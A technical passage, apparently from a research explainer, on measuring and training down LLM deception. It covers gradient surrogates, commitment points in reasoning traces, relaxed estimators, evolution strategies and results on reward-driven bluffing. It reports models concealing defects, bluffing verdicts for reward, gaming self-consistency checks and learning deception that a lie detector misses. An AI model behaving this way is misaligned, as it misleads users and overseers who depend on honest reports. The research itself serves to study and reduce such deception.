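The contrast is sharper when lies are rare. If every trace leaves a 0.1% chance of a lie, one trace is enough to compute the rate exactly, while measuring it to within 10% by sampling answers would take about 100,000 replies. If one trace in a thousand always leads to a lie and the others never do, the exact method needs as many traces as sampling answers would. *Think Before You Lie* reports high confidence, which suggests that reasoning models are often closer to the second case.

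Longer answers can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one written answer is again only part of q. The split between trace and answer also has to be chosen carefully, because the same characters can form different tokens depending on what follows. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the trace one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer. Training was unstable when they split the text at the full tag.

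### Averaging logarithms gives a different surrogate

Many researchers would average log q(z) over traces instead of q(z), since software reports log-probabilities. That average is lower than log D unless q is the same for every trace, and it can rise when D falls. In the two-trace example, the average of log q is −2.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, whereas D is 0.32. If training cuts the lie rate after the excuse trace from 95% to 85% and raises it after the factual trace from 5% to 8%, D falls to 0.311 but the average of log q rises to −1.82.

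Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested the difference on mathematics, where they trained models to reach known correct answers. These are success rates on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward used in training | Llama 3B, greedy | Llama 3B, sampled | Qwen 3B, greedy | Qwen 3B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the sampled answer is correct | 42.7% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
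| Probability of the correct answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 43.3% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 44.2% |

All three rewards give similar success with greedy decoding, but the log-probability reward does much worse when the model samples at temperature 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that this reward leads models to keep some probability on every plausible answer, because the logarithm heavily penalises a confident mistake. Sampling sometimes draws from this leftover probability, which greedy decoding ignores.

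The average log-probability of the correct answer also puts the trained Llama models in the wrong order for sampled accuracy. It is −0.79 for the model trained on log-probability and −2.63 for the one trained on 0/1 rewards, yet the second model is right more often when sampled. A surrogate for deception based on logarithms could likewise agree with a benchmark that uses greedy decoding but disagree with the deception rate that users encounter.

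With long written answers, the plain probability was so small that training on it achieved almost nothing. Training on log-probability worked, but the models nearly stopped reasoning. Llama's reasoning traces on mathematical proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9. If training on the log-probability of long honest replies had the same effect, the model could lose whatever honesty it gains from reasoning.

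### Where in the trace the lie becomes likely

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured how the deception rate changes as a trace unfolds. They built five environments in which a program can label each action from the state of the game:

- In a card game, a player bluffs about the rank of the cards it has put down.
- A maze guide, paid per instruction, recommends a move that is not on a shortest path.
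- An investment adviser recommends the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects for the client.
- A used-car seller conceals a known defect.
- A job candidate claims to hold a better offer.

The prompts create an incentive to deceive but contain no instruction to do so. The labels need no human judgement, although the maze label also counts honest navigation errors as deception.

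From each starting state, Merrill and Srivastava sampled several replies and kept one honest and one deceptive. They cut each reasoning trace at the end of a sentence, sampled 50 continuations from that point, and measured the fraction that ended in deception. They repeated this at 14 or 15 points per trace, using a search that concentrated on where this fraction changed most sharply. If adding one sentence raised the fraction by more than 0.3, they called that sentence a commitment point. With 50 continuations, a jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors.

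At least one commitment point appeared in 16.0% of deceptive traces from GPT-OSS-20B, 26.1% from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 40.6% from R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 58.2% from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On average, the first one came between 57% and 67% of the way through the trace. By contrast, 71.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's honest traces contained a fall of more than 0.3. This may be because deception was already likely in many of its scenarios before the reasoning began, which left little room for an upward jump.

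These jumps have a direct place in the gradient of D. Let p_k be the deception rate once the first k sentences are fixed, so that p_0 is D and the last p is the label of the finished reply. Then

∇D = E[Σ_k (p_k − p_{k−1}) ∇log π(s_k | s_1 … s_{k−1})]

where s_k is the kth sentence, including the answer. This follows from the score-function identity with p_{k−1} as the baseline for sentence k. Suppose the rate starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.75 over three sentences of reasoning, and the answer is then a lie. The four sentences get weights of 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.25. The ordinary estimator with a baseline of 0.20 would give each of them 0.80, including sentences that barely affected the outcome.

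Merrill and Srivastava do not compute this gradient, and their data would need reweighting first because they kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces. But the formula shows that a surrogate misses part of the gradient if it fixes the trace through a commitment point. In the example, fixing the first two sentences removes the 0.45 jump from the gradient, which then ignores how training changes the model's chance of writing the second sentence.

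### A large effect on one sentence, a smaller one on behaviour

Merrill and Srivastava then looked for attention heads that support the move into deception. They ranked heads by a first-order estimate, using the gradient of the teacher-forced log-probability of the deceptive commitment sentence with respect to each head's output. Next they replaced the outputs of the top heads with outputs from an honest continuation of the same trace, a technique called patching, and measured how far the probability of the original sentence fell. They chose the heads on the card game and tested them on new examples from it:

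| Model | Honest outputs patched in | Deceptive outputs from other traces patched in | Honest outputs, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 32.5% | 10.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.2% | 34.3% | 13.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.5% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4% | 67.1% | 27.9% |

The same heads also worked in the other environments, where patching lowered the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%.

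These percentages are reductions in the average probability per token, not in the deception rate. A 57.6% reduction per token would make a 20-token sentence nearly 30 million times less likely, but the model could still deceive with different wording.

The middle column shows how much the measure depends on exact wording. Outputs taken from other deceptive sentences should not make a model more honest, yet they produced more than half of the full effect in every model and almost nine tenths of it in GPT-OSS-20B. The likely reason, according to Merrill and Srivastava, is that the measure tracks one exact sentence and any foreign material disrupts it. The gap between the first two columns is better evidence of a link to honesty, but it is only about 8 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B.

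They did not sample replies from the patched models, and they acknowledge that patching targets the sentence, not later behaviour. They did measure the deception rate in sampled outputs for a related intervention in one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive outputs at the heads they had already selected, while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. They started from ten points per environment, each just before a commitment sentence and with a high deception rate. The rate fell in all five environments, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average.

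So the heads that the surrogate's gradient picked out affect sampled deception in the expected direction. The sizes of the steering and patching effects are harder to compare, because steering adds an average direction for a short time, whereas patching replaces the outputs throughout a sentence. Merrill and Srivastava regard the 11-point fall as a lower bound on what stronger steering could do, since the model can return to deception once the steering stops. Scoring the original deceptive sentences under the same steering would show how much their log-probability drops when the deception rate falls by 11 points.

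## Can the sampling step or the judge be replaced by something smooth?

Researchers can replace either the sampling step or the judge with something smooth, but they then get the gradient of a slightly different quantity from the deception rate. The score-function estimator uses only the judge's label for each reply, not the information inside the judge about which words led to that label. Using that information requires passing derivatives from the judge back through the tokens, but the random draw of each token blocks them.

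### Letting derivatives through a sampled token

The usual way around this starts from the Gumbel-max trick, a sampling method that separates the randomness from the model's probabilities. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to train reasoning models.

1. For each token i, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute g_i = −log(−log u), which is known as Gumbel noise.
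2. Add g_i to the token's log-probability, log p_i.
3. Pick the token with the largest total.

This picks token i with probability exactly p_i. Sampling is therefore the same as greedy decoding with noisy logits, and only the arg-max in step 3 lacks a useful derivative. Gumbel-softmax replaces the arg-max with a softmax:

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

τ is the relaxation temperature, which is separate from the sampling temperature. A language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding. The judge now receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by y, instead of the embedding of one token. With the noise held fixed, the judge's score has a derivative with respect to θ. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a speech generator this way, against a recogniser that predicts the intended text from the speech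 tokens.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the relaxed objective but biased for the original one. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, one a lie and one truthful, each a single token with probability 0.5, and the judge's score for a mixture is the lie's weight in it. The true derivative of D with respect to the logit gap is then 0.25.

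| Relaxation temperature τ | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 |

Lowering τ reduces the bias but increases the variance, because most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) recommends starting at a high τ and lowering it during training, though never to zero.

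The score-function estimator is unbiased in this example and has a standard deviation of 0.25, even without a baseline, so it beats the relaxation at τ = 0.1 on both measures. The relaxation is more useful on long replies, where the score-function estimator multiplies one label by the scores of all the tokens, relevant or not, while the relaxation gives each token its own derivative.

With the straight-through estimator, the model samples a real token, so the judge scores real text rather than mixtures. When computing derivatives, the program acts as if the judge had received the softmax probabilities, or the Gumbel-softmax weights in a popular variant. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that the estimator tends to have low variance, and that the judge's score has to be differentiable only at real tokens.

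The basic straight-through estimator introduces another bias, which *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains with an earlier result. The exact gradient depends on the difference between the judge's scores for two tokens. On average, the estimator replaces this difference with a straight-line extrapolation from the slope at one of the tokens, so it is accurate only if the score is nearly linear between them.

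A judge that is confident about real text can violate this badly. Suppose its score for a mixture with lie weight w is 3w² − 2w³. The score rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends, so the straight-through estimate is zero for every sample, although the true derivative is 0.25. Gumbel-softmax at τ = 1 gives 0.20 on average. ReinMax, a refinement of straight-through that uses the slopes at both tokens, also gives zero. It was also noisier than straight-through in Wang and Bui's test on a small autoencoder, with a standard deviation of 7.4 compared with 2.7.

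### Why a judge may misread mixtures

A judge trained on ordinary text was not trained on averages of several tokens, so its score for such a mixture is unreliable when the mixture is far from any real token. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance from the mixture to the nearest real token's embedding the "vocabulary error". Straight-through has no vocabulary error, but it has an "approximation error", the distance between the sampled token's embedding and the mixture that the derivatives pass through. Both errors tend to grow as the model becomes less certain of the next token, so Tejaswi and colleagues blend the two inputs, using mostly the mixture where the model is confident and mostly the sampled token where it is not. They report a 70% relative improvement over a reinforcement learning method that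 uses only the reward's value. Their models generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order, so the result may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows that a model's interpretation of a mixture can be far from an average. Backour blended three words with obvious colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%, and asked for the colour of the result. A faithful answer would give red a probability of 50%, but the model gave 99.5% on average. If a judge rounds mixtures to their largest component like this, it is in effect applying the arg-max itself, and most draws again give almost no gradient.

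Larger models preserved mixtures less well. On a scale from 0 (a hard threshold) to 1 (mixtures preserved exactly), Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13. Untrained networks with the same architectures scored 0.82 and 0.61, respectively. Backour did not test judges, but many judges are language models of this kind, and a developer would normally prefer a larger one.

Mixtures also distort generation, because each one goes back into the model as input for the next token. Even if the network's logits responded linearly to a mixture, it would average logits, not probabilities. Suppose the model lies with probability 0.99 after one token and 0.30 after another, and the two tokens are equally likely. Sampling gives a lie rate of 0.645. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.867.

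Zheng and colleagues found that training on mixtures works only in a narrow range of settings. Their models reason in Gumbel-softmax mixtures and then answer in ordinary tokens. The main runs used τ = 0.1 and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Training collapsed when they raised either τ to 0.25 or the threshold to 1.0, which turns truncation off. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to mixtures that fall outside the range of embeddings the model encountered in pre-training. When two tokens are equally likely, the share of draws in which neither gets at least 99% of the weight rises from 23% at τ = 0.1 to 52% at τ = 0.25.

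The experiment used a mathematics task and policy gradients computed from the noise, with no derivatives passing through a judge. It therefore shows how fragile mixtures are as inputs, but provides little evidence about the accuracy of relaxed gradients. The truncation that kept training stable also conflicts with the goal of a smooth deception rate, because it is the kind that puts jumps back into D.

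### Adding noise to the parameters

Evolution strategies add noise to the model's parameters instead of its logits. Let G(θ) be the greedy deception rate and let ε be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one per parameter. The average rate over slightly perturbed models,

G_σ(θ) = E[G(θ + σε)],

is smooth even though G is a step function, and its gradient is

∇G_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[G(θ + σε) ε]

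This is the score-function identity applied to random parameters instead of random replies. To estimate the gradient, researchers add random noise to the parameters of N copies of the model, measure each copy's greedy rate, and average the noise vectors, weighted by those rates. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only measured values and no derivatives. They work with any judge and any decoding method.

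In the two-reply example, a logit gap of −0.2 gives a greedy rate of 0 and a slope of 0. If the perturbations add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gap, greedy decoding produces the lie in 2.3% of the perturbed models, and the smoothed rate has a slope of 0.54. With a gap of −1, practically no perturbed model lies and the estimate is zero, so smoothing doesn't solve the problem of rare lies.

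*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to train all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and only 30 perturbed copies per step. On Countdown, a task where the model must write an arithmetic expression with a given value, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. The gap was much smaller in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the same task. Evolution strategies reached 75.1% after 100 steps, and GRPO reached 74.5%.

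After training on Countdown, the parameters had moved 87 times as far under evolution strategies as under GRPO, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Hoy and colleagues explain most of the movement under evolution strategies as a random walk through directions that barely affect the task. Their formula for the squared distance is α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, it gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

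Over four tasks trained in sequence, the random movement lowered MMLU accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports forgetting, with parameter changes roughly 1,000 times as large as GRPO's.

A noisy gradient estimate can be good enough for training even if it describes ∇G_σ poorly. If the rate is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the cosine between the estimate and the true smoothed gradient is about √(N/d), or 0.0001 for N = 30 copies of a model with d = 4 billion parameters. To find out whether a particular training step raises the deception rate, it is better to take the step and measure the rate again.

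Smoothing over parameters is more attractive for tests that compare two separate answers, as MASK does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. It used evolution strategies to reward agreement between the two. Qwen2.5 3B's score on a measure of self-knowledge, where 0 is chance and around 1 is moderate ability, rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

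Park and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that backpropagation cannot compute gradients across separate runs of a model, which is their reason for choosing this method. A score-function estimator with one term for each answer can do it. But perturbing the parameters changes both answers at once, which avoids deriving the extra term. A model can still game the comparison, as it can with MASK. When Park and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, a model could score well by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance, so they also rewarded correct answers.

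### Scores in place of a yes/no verdict

A judge that outputs a single token, such as "True" or "False", also assigns a probability to each verdict. This probability, or its logarithm, can replace the 0/1 label. It varies between replies that would get the same label, so a group of eight honest replies no longer gives a gradient of exactly zero.

Researchers can also use the slope of this score without feeding mixtures to the judge. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the log-probability of the judge's verdict with respect to each token's embedding and uses the results to divide the reward among the tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on research questions, this gave a test score of 68.9, compared with 65.9 when every token got the same credit. The update is a biased estimate of the policy gradient, because a token's share of the reward depends on later text.

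*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) relies on the slope even less, using it only to suggest single-token edits to sampled replies. The method then scores the edited text exactly and keeps the edits that improve the score. When the task was to fill a gap in a story with eight tokens, this improved the best of eight replies but not the average.

A linear probe gives another smooth score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a logistic regression on a model's internal activations as its lie detector, trained on examples labelled truthful or deceptive. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a frozen probe to examine models that have learned to bluff. Training with a lie detector has produced honest models under some conditions and undetected deception under others.

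### When favouring a higher score raises the deception rate

Let S(y) be any fixed score for a reply, such as a judge's verdict probability or a probe's reading from a frozen copy of the model. To favour higher scores slightly, multiply each reply's probability by exp(βS(y)), with β small and positive, and rescale the results to sum to 1. At β = 0, the probability of reply y changes at a rate of π(y)(S(y) − E[S]). Multiplying by the label J and adding up gives

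dD/dβ = E[S J] − E[S] D = Cov(S, J) = D(1 − D) × (average score of lies − average score of honest replies)

On a single prompt, D therefore rises exactly when the score and the label are positively correlated across the model's replies. If the score is meant to measure deception, training should lower it, and a positive correlation then makes D fall.

Averaging the judge's log-probabilities instead of its probabilities can reverse whether lies or honest replies score higher. Suppose the judge gives half of the lies a 0.9 probability of being deceptive, the other half 0.001, and every honest reply 0.1. The average probability is higher for lies than for honest replies (0.45 against 0.1), but the average log-probability is lower (−3.5 against −2.3).

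Over several prompts, the change in D is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so a correlation across a whole benchmark can be misleading. Suppose a model lies 80% of the time on prompt A, where lies score 0.8 and honest replies score 0.9, and 20% of the time on prompt B, where lies score 0.1 and honest replies score 0.2. Across both prompts, lies average 0.66 and honest replies average 0.34, yet favouring high scores lowers the lie rate on each prompt.

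The condition covers only small changes in probability. It also assumes that training reweights replies as described, but a gradient step in a network with shared parameters can change their probabilities in other proportions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a stronger result for picking the highest-scoring of k sampled replies. If the probability of misalignment never falls as the score rises, this selection cannot make misalignment less common, and neither can increasing k. If the probability never rises with the score, neither can make misalignment more common.

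Even if a score is positively correlated with lying, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample can lower the lie rate. Suppose 60% of replies are plain truths that score 0, 30% are lies that score 0.8, and 10% are heavily hedged truths that score 1. Score and lying are positively correlated, and picking the highest-scoring of four replies raises the lie rate from 30% to 53%. But the highest-scoring of 16 replies is usually a hedged truth, so the lie rate falls to 19%.

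Africa and Mani tested seven methods of training a model to agree with itself, using models fine-tuned to misbehave in known ways. They measured reward hacking, sycophancy, emergent misalignment and reliance on spurious correlations, but not deceptive alignment. The misalignment rate usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies, too little for selection to explain the larger changes they saw. Training on a single unselected reply per prompt often reduced reward hacking just as much. They conclude that most of the effect came from fine-tuning on text that differed from the model's usual output. Selection did seem to matter for sycophancy, which rose by 4.2 percentage points when they trained on the model's most confident replies and fell by 0.7 when they trained on unselected greedy replies.

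## Can gradients predict when reward training teaches a model to bluff?

In controlled experiments from *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, gradients measured before training predicted whether a model would bluff more or less at first. They did not always predict where a run would end, because training changed the quantities that the prediction depended on. The paper uses the log-odds of the honest verdict as a surrogate to predict a greedy rate.

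They measured bluffing, which here means giving a verdict that earns a reward whether or not it is true. Bluffing can include sincere mistakes, so it is broader than lying in the MASK sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same word for how models answer when a test rewards guessing by marking answers only as right or wrong.

### A verdict that always pays

In the main example, a model reads a specification and a Python function and says whether the function is correct. It can reply BUGGY and attach a counterexample, which is an input on which the function fails. A program can check this by running the function and a correct reference version on the same input. The model can also reply CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can confirm. The reward is

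- b for CORRECT, whether or not the function is correct
- r for BUGGY with a valid counterexample
- 0 for BUGGY with an invalid counterexample

In one item, a function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises by d, but it computes a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7, but the right answer is 9, so a reply that gives this input earns r. Replying CORRECT is a bluff and always earns b. Hidden tests could have exposed every bug in the data, but Bottman and Oblomkov left them out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

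Honesty is the share of buggy programs on which the model's greedy reply is BUGGY.

### The threshold from a single group

Let p be the probability that a counterexample is valid. An attempt to find one earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. GRPO reinforces replies that earn more than their group's average. In a group of n replies with k bluffs, the expected advantage is ((n − k)/n)(b − pr) for each bluff and (k/n)(pr − b) for each attempt.

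The table gives these advantages for a group of eight with two bluffs and six attempts, where b = 0.3 and p = 0.7.

| r | Average reward of an attempt | Average reward in the group | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.285 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3375 | −0.0375 | +0.0125 |

The mixture of bluffs and attempts changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. On average, training favours the attempt when pr/b is above 1 and the bluff when it is below 1, but individual groups can still favour the opposite response. For example, if five of the six counterexamples are valid at r = 0.4, the attempts average 0.33 and score higher than the bluffs.

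This threshold assumes that the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is valid, the only rewards are r and b, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the push the same size however close r is to b. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for one of their models to about pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model this way.

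### How correct programs pull on the verdict

The training data also contains correct programs. On these, CORRECT is true and earns b, while BUGGY can never earn anything, so training makes CORRECT more likely. All programs share the model's parameters, so CORRECT also becomes more likely on the buggy ones. The full condition adds this effect to the comparison of pr with b.

1. Let h be the probability of BUGGY on a given program and x its log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)). The gradient of the verdict's log-probability is (1 − h)∇x for BUGGY and −h∇x for CORRECT. Weighting these by the advantages and adding them up over the group gives a push P∇x. The expected value of P is (n − 1)h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward between BUGGY and CORRECT, which is pr − b on a buggy program and −b on a correct one.
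2. A gradient step of size η adds up the pushes from every program i in the batch. To first order, it changes the log-odds on program j by η Σ_i P_i ⟨∇x_i, ∇x_j⟩.
3. Replace each inner product by its average for that kind of pair, K for two buggy programs and sK for one buggy and one correct program. The expected change in log-odds on a buggy program outside the batch is then a positive constant times W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o b.

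Here W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over buggy programs, W_o is the same sum over correct programs, and p̃ is the average of p over buggy programs, weighted by h(1 − h). These weights are the counterpart of the factor D(1 − D) in the gradient of D, so programs that almost always get the same verdict hardly count. The honest verdict therefore becomes more likely when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o/W_t

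The coupling s measures how far a push from correct programs moves the verdict on a buggy program, relative to an equal push from buggy programs. If s is 0, correct programs don't affect that verdict, and the condition reduces to the single-group threshold.

A batch of four programs shows how much κ can matter:

| Program | h | Weight h(1 − h) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy, first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
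| Buggy, second | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Correct, first | 0.3 | 0.21 | – |
| Correct, second | 0.2 | 0.16 | – |

If b = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the plain average of p is 0.75 and pr/b is 1.5, well above the simple threshold. But the weighted average p̃ is only 0.68, so p̃r/b is 1.36. With s = 0.9, κ is 0.98, and the next step makes bluffing more likely. If training then lowers h to 0.02 on both correct programs, κ drops to 0.10 and the same reward makes the honest verdict more likely.

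Replacing the inner products with averages is an assumption, but it is harmless on average if the inner products vary independently of how strongly each program affects the update. A weaker assumption is enough for the sampled bluffing rate. The gradient of the expected number of honest verdicts is the sum of h(1 − h)∇x over buggy programs, and Bottman and Oblomkov estimate s from average gradients with these same weights. If p were the same for every buggy program, the condition would give the exact first-order direction of change in the expected rate, apart from the effect of the counterexample text on the verdict. The averaging assumption matters more for predictions about individual programs.

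To measure s, Bottman and Oblomkov used teacher forcing to compute the log-odds of the two verdicts directly after each prompt, and took the gradient. They split the buggy programs at random into two halves with average gradients G₁ and G₂, and called the average gradient over the correct programs G_o. They estimated s by dividing the mean of ⟨G₁, G_o⟩ and ⟨G₂, G_o⟩ by ⟨G₁, G₂⟩. The split prevents any program's gradient from being multiplied by itself.

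The coupling κ was 0.89 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and 0.99 for a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, so an update that changed the verdict on one kind of program changed the verdict on the other almost as much. Rescaling the gradients as the Adam optimiser does lowered the Qwen figure only to 0.84. Without this rescaling, 1 + κ is about 1.9 for Qwen and 2.0 for Phi. In both models p̃ was lower than p, so the full condition requires a ratio pr/b of about 2.1.

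### The simple threshold in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov first tested how well pr/b = 1, with p measured before training, predicts where runs end. Their main task uses Datalog, a logic-programming language. The model receives facts and rules and says whether a goal follows from them. Answering DERIVABLE earns at least b even without a valid proof, as CORRECT does in the code task. When the goal does not follow, answering UNDERIVABLE earns r if the model also lists everything that does follow, which a program can check exactly.

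The first six conditions used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on proofs two or three levels deep. In two "sharpened" conditions, earlier training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists had raised p. The seventh condition used school mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the verdict that is always rewarded.

A run "survives" if greedy honesty is at least 60% at the last evaluation and "collapses" if it is at most 20%. For mathematics, honesty is the share of problems the model answers. Among the ratios at which all runs had the same outcome, the last two columns give those closest to the threshold.

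| Condition | p before training | pr/b where all runs collapse | pr/b where all runs survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

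No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but three code runs with ratios of 1.25 and 1.6 ended only 39% to 58% honest. On depth-2 Datalog and mathematics, models also avoided collapse at ratios slightly below 1. Most entries in the last two columns are based on one or two runs, and the gaps for code are wide.

### An early dip and a ceiling

The full condition predicts how runs start, including cases where the simple threshold predicts the wrong direction. The code results below come from one run for each pair of model and ratio. Before training, Qwen called 80% of correct programs correct, and Phi called 74% of them correct.

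| Model and pr/b | Honest on buggy programs: before | Step 10 | Step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.95 | 66% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, 1.25 | 66% | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen, 2 | 66% | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen, 3 | 66% | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Phi, 0.95 | 65% | 39% | 3% | 100% |
| Phi, 1.6 | 65% | 45% | 58% | 86% |
| Phi, 2 | 65% | 55% | 66% | 78% |
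| Phi, 3 | 65% | 72% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen's honesty fell to 0% by step 30 and then began to recover, whereas the simple threshold predicts a rise from the start. The full condition predicts the fall because 1.25 is below 2.1. It also predicts the recovery, since κ shrinks as the model settles on CORRECT for the correct programs. At a ratio of 3, honesty rose immediately in both runs.

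Removing the correct programs from the training data sets κ to 0. In the only run that did this, with Qwen at a ratio of 1.25, honesty rose to 92% by step 10. But training no longer constrained the model's verdicts on correct programs, and by step 30 it called all of them buggy.

The same spillover limits how much a developer can usefully pay for the honest verdict. Let s′ be the coupling in the other direction, which measures how far pushes from buggy programs move the verdict on correct ones. Correct programs start to drift towards BUGGY when

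p̃r/b > 1 + W_o/(s′W_t)

Based on the measured couplings, this ceiling is a plain ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models called correct programs correct about as often at step 100 as before training. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs they called correct fell to 13% for Qwen and 30% for Phi within 40 steps, and had recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100.

The ratio of 3 ranks best by bluffing rate alone, but a ratio of 2 gives higher accuracy when averaged over buggy and correct programs. Qwen scores 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at 3, compared with 73% before training. Phi scores 72% and 69.5%, compared with 69.5% before training. These runs are evidence that a ceiling exists, but its position is uncertain because no run tested a ratio between 2 and 3.

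The Datalog runs test the timing. In five depth-2 runs with ratios from 1.07 to 1.6, 1 + κ started above p̃r/b and fell to it between steps 11 and 18, but honesty in the training samples kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Momentum causes part of the delay, because Adam updates the parameters using a running average of past gradients, which still includes the early push towards bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov accounted for momentum and predicted that honesty would turn at steps 22 to 30, still 4 to 8 steps too early. Sampling noise could explain most of the individual errors, but all five predictions were too early.

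### Two rewards with the same starting push

The success rate p also changes during training. To isolate its effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gives the honest verdict a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whatever the attached list contains. At the start, the two rewards push the verdict equally hard on average, so the log-odds surrogate makes nearly the same one-step prediction for both.

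The checker and the lottery led to opposite results. At pr/b = 0.95 on depth-2 Datalog, four runs with the checker fell to 6–48% honest, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 0% or 1% honest.

The checker rewards only valid lists, so the model gets better at writing them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. Honesty recovers if this happens before the model stops attempting lists, and the "race" in the title is between these two changes. Under the lottery, a better list gets no extra reward. To check whether the model had simply stopped attempting hard instances, Bottman and Oblomkov compared its later attempts with the original model's results on the same instances. They attributed about 11 points of a 12-point rise to better lists and 1 point to easier instances.

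Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checker runs survived, two ended undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

Even the exact gradient of the bluffing rate at the start of training would barely distinguish the two rewards. The first step under the checker makes valid lists more likely, but this affects the verdict mainly by changing the rewards that later replies earn. Forecasting the end of training therefore requires a model of how p will change, as well as the gradient of the log-odds.

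A developer can also update the forecast by measuring the model's success rate, p, again. At r/b = 1.39, the original depth-3 model had a ratio of 0.92 and ended between 20% and 47% honest in three runs. After sharpening raised its success rate, its ratio at the same r/b was 1.07, and it ended between 78% and 82% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward and reducing it only once the current success rate puts the ratio above 1. This rule may be stricter than necessary, since one model whose ratio was 0.93 when they reduced the reward dipped to 29% honest but still ended at 83%.

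### A forecast recorded before the runs

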